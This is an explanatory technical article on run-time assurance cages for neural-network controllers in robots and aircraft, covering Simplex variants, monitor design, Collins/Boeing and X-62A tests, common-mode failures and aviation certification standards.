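Two sensible rules can contradict each other. Suppose the robot has a wall 2 m ahead and a truck 2 m behind that is approaching at 4 m/s, and the same rule applies to both gaps. The robot can then drive towards the wall at no more than 1 m/s. The gap to the truck may also shrink by at most 1 m/s, so the robot must drive at 3 m/s or faster. No speed meets both limits, so the optimisation has no solution and the filter has no command to send.

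Designers can prove beforehand that in every state at least one command within the motors' limits satisfies all the rules. This amounts to finding a safe set for all the dangers together, which is the same hard problem as before. They can also allow the less important rule to be broken, but then they lose its guarantee. In the docking study, the switch with a formula ranked its rules this way, giving priority to the distance-dependent speed limit. Another option is to use a simulated backup. If the filter only lets the machine enter states from which the backup works, the backup's own command is always available.

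A filter can also leave a machine safe but stuck. If an obstacle lies directly between a robot and its goal, the filter may remove the forward part of the command and leave nothing. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. "Asymptotically stable" means that the robot returns to the same spot after a small push. In Rushby's terms, the filter has prevented a fault of commission but caused a fault of omission. The filter doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach its goal, but a planner that knows about the obstacle can steer around it.

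### The effort of proving a filter

Hess and colleagues relate these filters to industrial safety standards, which require engineers to show that the risk is acceptably low. They express the rate of severe harm as the product of four factors: how often the controller behaves dangerously, how often this leads to a critical event, how often nothing can control that event, and how often severe harm then results. If a controller behaves dangerously once in 100 hours and each of the other factors is one in ten, severe harm occurs once in 100,000 hours. The filter reduces the third factor, in theory to zero.

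This would require exact knowledge of the machine's limits, the disturbances and the obstacles. Hess and colleagues also warn that proving the safe set of a complicated machine can take as much effort as validating the controller itself. The filter might then save no work for a single controller that never changes. The effort is easier to justify when one proof covers many controllers, as at the Robotarium, where a new program may arrive several times a day.

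## From 2019: neural-network controllers under run-time assurance

Retraining a neural network produces a new program, so a proof that covers any controller is as useful for networks as it was for strangers' programs at the Robotarium. But two restrictions made the Simplex architecture a poor fit for neural networks. After one dangerous command, the primary controller stayed off until somebody re-enabled it by hand. The backup controller also needed its own proof, which engineers can rarely supply for a fast aircraft or a crowd of robots. Researchers at Stony Brook University and their colleagues removed the first restriction in 2019 and the second in 2021.

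### Handing control back to the network

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use each intervention to retrain the network.

1. The monitor simulates the network's command for one time step. If the backup could not keep the machine safe from the resulting state, the backup takes over.
2. While the backup is in control, the network goes on computing commands. They don't reach the machine, but a simulation shows where each one would have led.
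3. A training program adjusts the network. Commands that the monitor would have rejected earn a large penalty, and the others earn a reward that depends on performance.
4. Once the machine is far enough from danger, the monitor returns control to the retrained network.

In the main test, a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s crossed a field of 12 obstacles. It could stop from full speed in 0.2 m. With a required clearance of 0.2 m and an allowance of 1 cm for gaps between the sensors, the backup took over at full speed about 0.41 m from an obstacle. The network regained control only at 0.81 m. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five time steps, and it prevents rapid switching between the controllers. A bad choice of this extra distance would cause more switching but would not make the rover unsafe, because the monitor still checks every command.

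The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the training program about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without the cage.

| Outcome of the run | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The network issued a command that the monitor would have rejected | 100 | 8 |
| The rover ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| The rover reached its target | 865 | 970 |

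These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrates on situations the rover actually meets. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain might be smaller in a new field. The retrained controller also still fails in eight runs out of 1,000, so it still needs its safety cage.

Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Injected insulin cannot be removed from the body, so the backup can only switch off the pump, and the monitor has to predict how the insulin already injected will affect the patient. The researchers started with a deliberately undertrained network, and the monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, this gives 95% confidence that the retrained network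 needs an intervention in no more than one run in 3,200, if real patients respond like the simulated ones.

### A backup that nobody has verified

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, let both controllers be black boxes. Instead of proving beforehand that the backup always works, they check each of its plans before the machine depends on it. One cycle goes as follows:

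1. The primary controller proposes a single command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe for ever, such as a standstill.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old sequence.
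5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the rest remains as the reserve for the next cycle.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall and its control loop runs once per second. The vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², and its primary controller always commands it to hold its current speed.

| Cycle | Speed | Distance to the wall | Proposed sequence | Distance it needs | What the vehicle does |
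|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m/s | 26 m | Hold, brake, brake | 20 m | Holds its speed |
| 2 | 10 m/s | 16 m | Hold, brake, brake | 20 m | Brakes, as stored in cycle 1 |
| 3 | 5 m/s | 8.5 m | Hold, brake | 7.5 m | Holds its speed |
| 4 | 5 m/s | 3.5 m | Hold, brake | 7.5 m | Brakes, as stored in cycle 3, and stops 1 m short |

If the backup program had crashed after the first cycle, the vehicle would still have stopped, because the monitor had already stored a complete plan for stopping. The primary controller regains control in the third cycle without any special rule. A predictive safety filter similarly falls back on its previous plan, but here any program, including a neural network, can do the planning.

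The safety proof is a short induction. The first stored sequence is safe, and the monitor replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, so the machine always has a safe sequence to follow. Engineers no longer have to trust the backup, but they still have to trust the monitor's check, the model in its simulation, the measurement of the current state, the first sequence, and the computer that runs the monitor on time. A monitor that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy the proof. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: a safe sequence always exists after its commands, the backup always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

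In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. In another, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original ACAS Xu lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and its designers had mainly considered encounters between two aircraft. The table compares the networks controlling the aircraft directly with the same networks as a backup under Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

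| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

On their own, the networks kept four aircraft safe but sent them on much larger detours than necessary. With fifteen aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a traffic pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

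The margin of half a foot is only possible because the monitor's model and the simulated aircraft are identical. In real air, a gust could erase it, although 1,500 feet is three times the usual threshold for a near collision. Computing time is a harder problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. One processor core simulating all fifteen could predict only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second cycle, while the aircraft needed almost two minutes to cross the circle. The proof also assumes that the system controls every aircraft, so it doesn't cover an outside aircraft that enters the circle.

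### Steering along a runway by camera

Boeing developed a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. From camera images, it estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline. In a programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Collins Aerospace built a cage around this network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how three monitors estimate the same distance by other means:

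- **GPS:** The preferred monitor adds up the sideways movement measured by satellite navigation.
- **Computer vision:** A conventional program looks for the edges of the painted line. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- **Inertial sensors:** The last resort adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate.

The inertial monitor is reliable only for a short time. If its sensor reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the estimated position is wrong by ½ · 0.01 · t² metres after t seconds, which is 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute.

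The cage can command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest. Suppose an aircraft travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and is drifting at an angle of 5° towards the runway edge, 2 m away. It needs 25 m to stop and would move 2.2 m sideways in that distance, so it would leave the pavement. At 5 m/s it would move only about 0.5 m sideways. Slowing down early therefore gives the network time to correct the drift and avoids a needless stop on a runway where another aircraft may be about to land.

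The engineers tested the cage with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft within its limits. The project's website, Assured Autonomy, also shows how the aircraft behaves with a simulated defect and how the monitors respond. Cofer does not report how many times the monitors intervened. Defective networks are a good test for missed detections, but only long runs with a good network would show how often the cage stops an aircraft unnecessarily.

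Boeing has also tried automated taxiing on a real aircraft. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports demonstrations with a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California.

### Avoiding other aircraft

The second task for Collins and Boeing was a network that avoids collisions in flight. The network proposes a manoeuvre as five waypoints. An assessment program compares the path through these waypoints with the predicted path of the other aircraft, and if the two come too close, the cage uses a conventional avoidance program instead. The guarantee holds only under stated assumptions about how the other aircraft behaves, just as the following distance for cars assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake.

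Cofer (2023) presents tests with ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. The storm matters because a path clear of traffic may lead into bad weather. The team combined the cage with offline verification, using Marabou, a program that checks mathematical properties of neural networks. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, the abstract of a talk, reports a flight demonstration in which run-time assurance protected the aircraft from the network's unintended behaviour. A few staged encounters can show that the switch works in the air, but they can't establish a failure rate.

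### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

Dogfighting leaves less room for error. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified in the early 1990s to imitate the handling of other aircraft. It already had a safety cage because its crews had always flown experimental control laws. If the aircraft exceeds preset limits, the system disengages the experimental controller and a safety pilot on board takes over with the normal controls. The safety pilot can also disengage the controller at any time. NASA's F-15 had a similar arrangement, but on the X-62A the experimental controller flew the whole aircraft.

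In December 2022, agents trained by machine learning flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to DARPA, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the agents during the dogfights. DARPA's announcement did not include the number of automatic disengagements.

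If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they could have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, less than the 1.5 seconds that the designers of Auto GCAS allowed for an alert pilot to react. At such distances the safety pilot is a weak backup, so safety depends on the separation rules and automatic limits that apply earlier.

The programme made 21 flights up to September 2023. Even if pilots had not intervened on any of them, Ladkin and Littlewood's rule would give 95% confidence only that intervention is needed on at most one flight in seven. Strictly, the evidence is weaker, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, and each change restarts the count of flights.

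The XQ-58A, a large drone, has no safety pilot. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, report that learned agents first flew it in July 2023. The agents received the safety limits as one of their inputs. Before the flight, the test squadron analysed the hazards with STPA, a method that examines how each command in a system could cause harm, much as analysts using SMOF did for robots. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) had used STPA to find safety rules for a network flying in formation, with a cage for collision avoidance and a geofence.

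Testing on small drones is cheaper than testing on spacecraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), the Air Force Research Laboratory used drones in place of spacecraft to test learned controllers under run-time assurance.

### Separating the network from the cage

Sha had required that faults in the unverified software must not corrupt the monitor or the backup. This is hard to ensure with neural networks because they usually depend on large software libraries and an operating system such as Linux, which may respond late or give an attacker a way in. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) separate the network from its cage with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides one chip into two isolated virtual computers. One contains the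 network, and the other contains the monitor, the backup and the connections to the motors. Three of the seven researchers have ties to the company that makes this hypervisor.

Their first machine was a pendulum balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. The network had 769 parameters. As in Sha's design, the monitor calculated an instability index from the state. The index was 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid of states from which the backup could recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control when it fell to 0.1. It also took over if the network's output was late. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, the backup steadied it, and the network resumed control.

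Two details weaken the guarantee. The monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that stability requires the prediction. They left it out because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Timing was also tight, with the longest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network taking 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds.

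The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor using lidar. Near a wall or obstacle, the cage capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person released it. The researchers tested the cage in several ways:

| Test | What the cage did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drive | No stop | The rover reached the end |
| Constant command near the top speed of 3 m/s, towards a wall | Capped the speed, then stopped the rover | No collision |
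| A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | Triggered a stop within 0.1 s | The rover stopped |
| A simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | Capped the speed in bends and when the rover swerved | The rover reached the end without a stop |

Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms or missed dangers, but they report no long series of runs from which to calculate a rate. The side zones are also less cautious than the front one, because wide zones would have stopped the rover constantly in a two-metre-wide corridor. They consider the side zones sufficient because the network can't command more than 1 m/s. The cage therefore relies on a speed limit in the controller it is supposed to contain, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover coped at 2 m/s, but this single result doesn't show that the side zones would work at 3 m/s.

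The rover's protected computer also ran Linux, though in a reduced version without internet access. The hypervisor keeps faults in the neural network's software from reaching the monitor, but it can't remove faults from the monitor's own operating system.

### Errors that the network and the cage share

A conventional controller usually receives measurements such as speed and distance, but a network may also estimate its situation from camera images. If the cage relies on the network's estimates, it has the same errors. For example, if the taxiing network estimated that the aircraft was 0.2 m from the centreline when it was really 4 m away, a cage using that estimate would approve every command while the aircraft rolled onto the grass.

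Cofer lists four things a monitor can examine: the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the machine. Checks on inputs and internal activity can detect that an image is unfamiliar, but the network may still be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one. Only a separate measurement of the aircraft's state can show that it is about to leave the runway, regardless of the network's output.

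Separate programs can still fail together if they use the same sensor. The taxiing cage's vision program works differently from the network, but dirt on a shared lens could cause errors in both. Suppose the network makes a serious error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the failures are independent, an error goes unnoticed once in ten million hours. If instead one in a hundred of the network's errors has a cause that also makes the monitor fail, an error goes unnoticed about once in 100,000 hours.

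The rover has this problem too. The protected computer reduces the lidar data to three distances, ahead and to either side, and both the monitor and the network use them. If the lidar fails to register a glass door, neither has any other way to detect it. Nesti and colleagues argue that a sensor usually misses an obstacle only when it is broken or spoofed, and they recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

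Cofer also asks whether the monitors and the backup can be simpler to verify than the network. Supervising the steering requires less accuracy than steering does, so GPS may be accurate enough for the monitor but not for the controller. A monitor with a one-metre error can still keep an aircraft on a wide runway if it leaves a margin, whereas a steering system with the same error would follow the centreline badly. This difference mostly disappears on a narrow taxiway, where the monitor would need to be almost as precise as the network.

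### Does a network come to depend on its cage?

To protect the machine, engineers often leave the cage on while a network learns by trial and error, so the network may never encounter the consequences of its own mistakes. Phan and colleagues tested this with a simulated pendulum and two learning algorithms. In one method, a filter replaced each dangerous command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own dangerous command, and the attempt ended safely.

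After a million training steps, they tested the networks without a cage in 1,000 runs of up to 500 steps. The networks trained on replacement commands issued a dangerous command in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties never issued one. The replacement method's training data contained only safe commands, so nothing in it linked the network's own dangerous commands with a bad result.

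In 2022 Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues, including researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, examined the question more broadly in an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a method at a time to measure its effect. They trained agents to control a simulated pendulum and dock simulated spacecraft, both without a cage and with several kinds of cage. They also varied whether the agent was penalized and whether it learned from its own command or the cage's correction. They then tested the agents with the cage switched off.

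Agents came to depend on the cage in some cases, and the researchers concluded that training with a cage always carries this risk. A well-designed reward generally mattered more than protection during training. They found that training without a cage but with penalties worked best when crashes during training do no harm, as in a simulator. When training has to be safe, the best choice was a cage with a penalty for each intervention, as Kuutti and colleagues had used for their simulated cars.

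ASTM's warning about relying on a cage to make up for a poor controller also applies to a network that depends on its cage, even if the cage always stays on. If the network issues a dangerous command every ten seconds, a cage that misses one in 10,000 lets one through after about 28 hours on average. It is therefore useful to test the network in simulation without its cage, even if nobody intends to operate it that way.

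### What a monitor counts for in certification

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then look for code that the tests never reached, because it may contain an unintended function. This check reveals little about a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code and no individual parameter corresponds to a requirement. Cofer proposes accepting that the network may behave in unintended ways and proving that the cage stops this behavior from endangering the aircraft.

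ASTM F3269 allows this reasoning for a component without any aviation assurance, provided that the surrounding parts meet the full requirement. ARP4754, the general standard for aircraft systems, is stricter. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A monitor can therefore lower the network's required level only as far as C.

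Engineers then need a way to show that a network meets level C. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to develop one. The group's standard, ARP6983/ED-324, sets out a development process for aviation products that contain machine learning, from collecting the data to testing the finished model. A monitor can affect how demanding that process has to be, through the safety analysis of the whole system, but it doesn't replace the process.

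The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar position. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers first to provide evidence about the data, the training and the model, and to make the system's behaviour understandable to users. If an unacceptable risk remains, they can add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, for example by monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI. The Boeing demonstrations that Warwick describes were part of a joint project with EASA to work out what such rules should require.

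The 2024 guidance didn't yet cover reinforcement learning, the method behind Neural Simplex and the agents on the XQ-58A. The planned scope of ARP6983/ED-324 was also limited to models that engineers train and freeze before deployment. A network that Neural Simplex retrained in flight would no longer match its certification evidence after the first intervention, though the proof for its cage would still hold.
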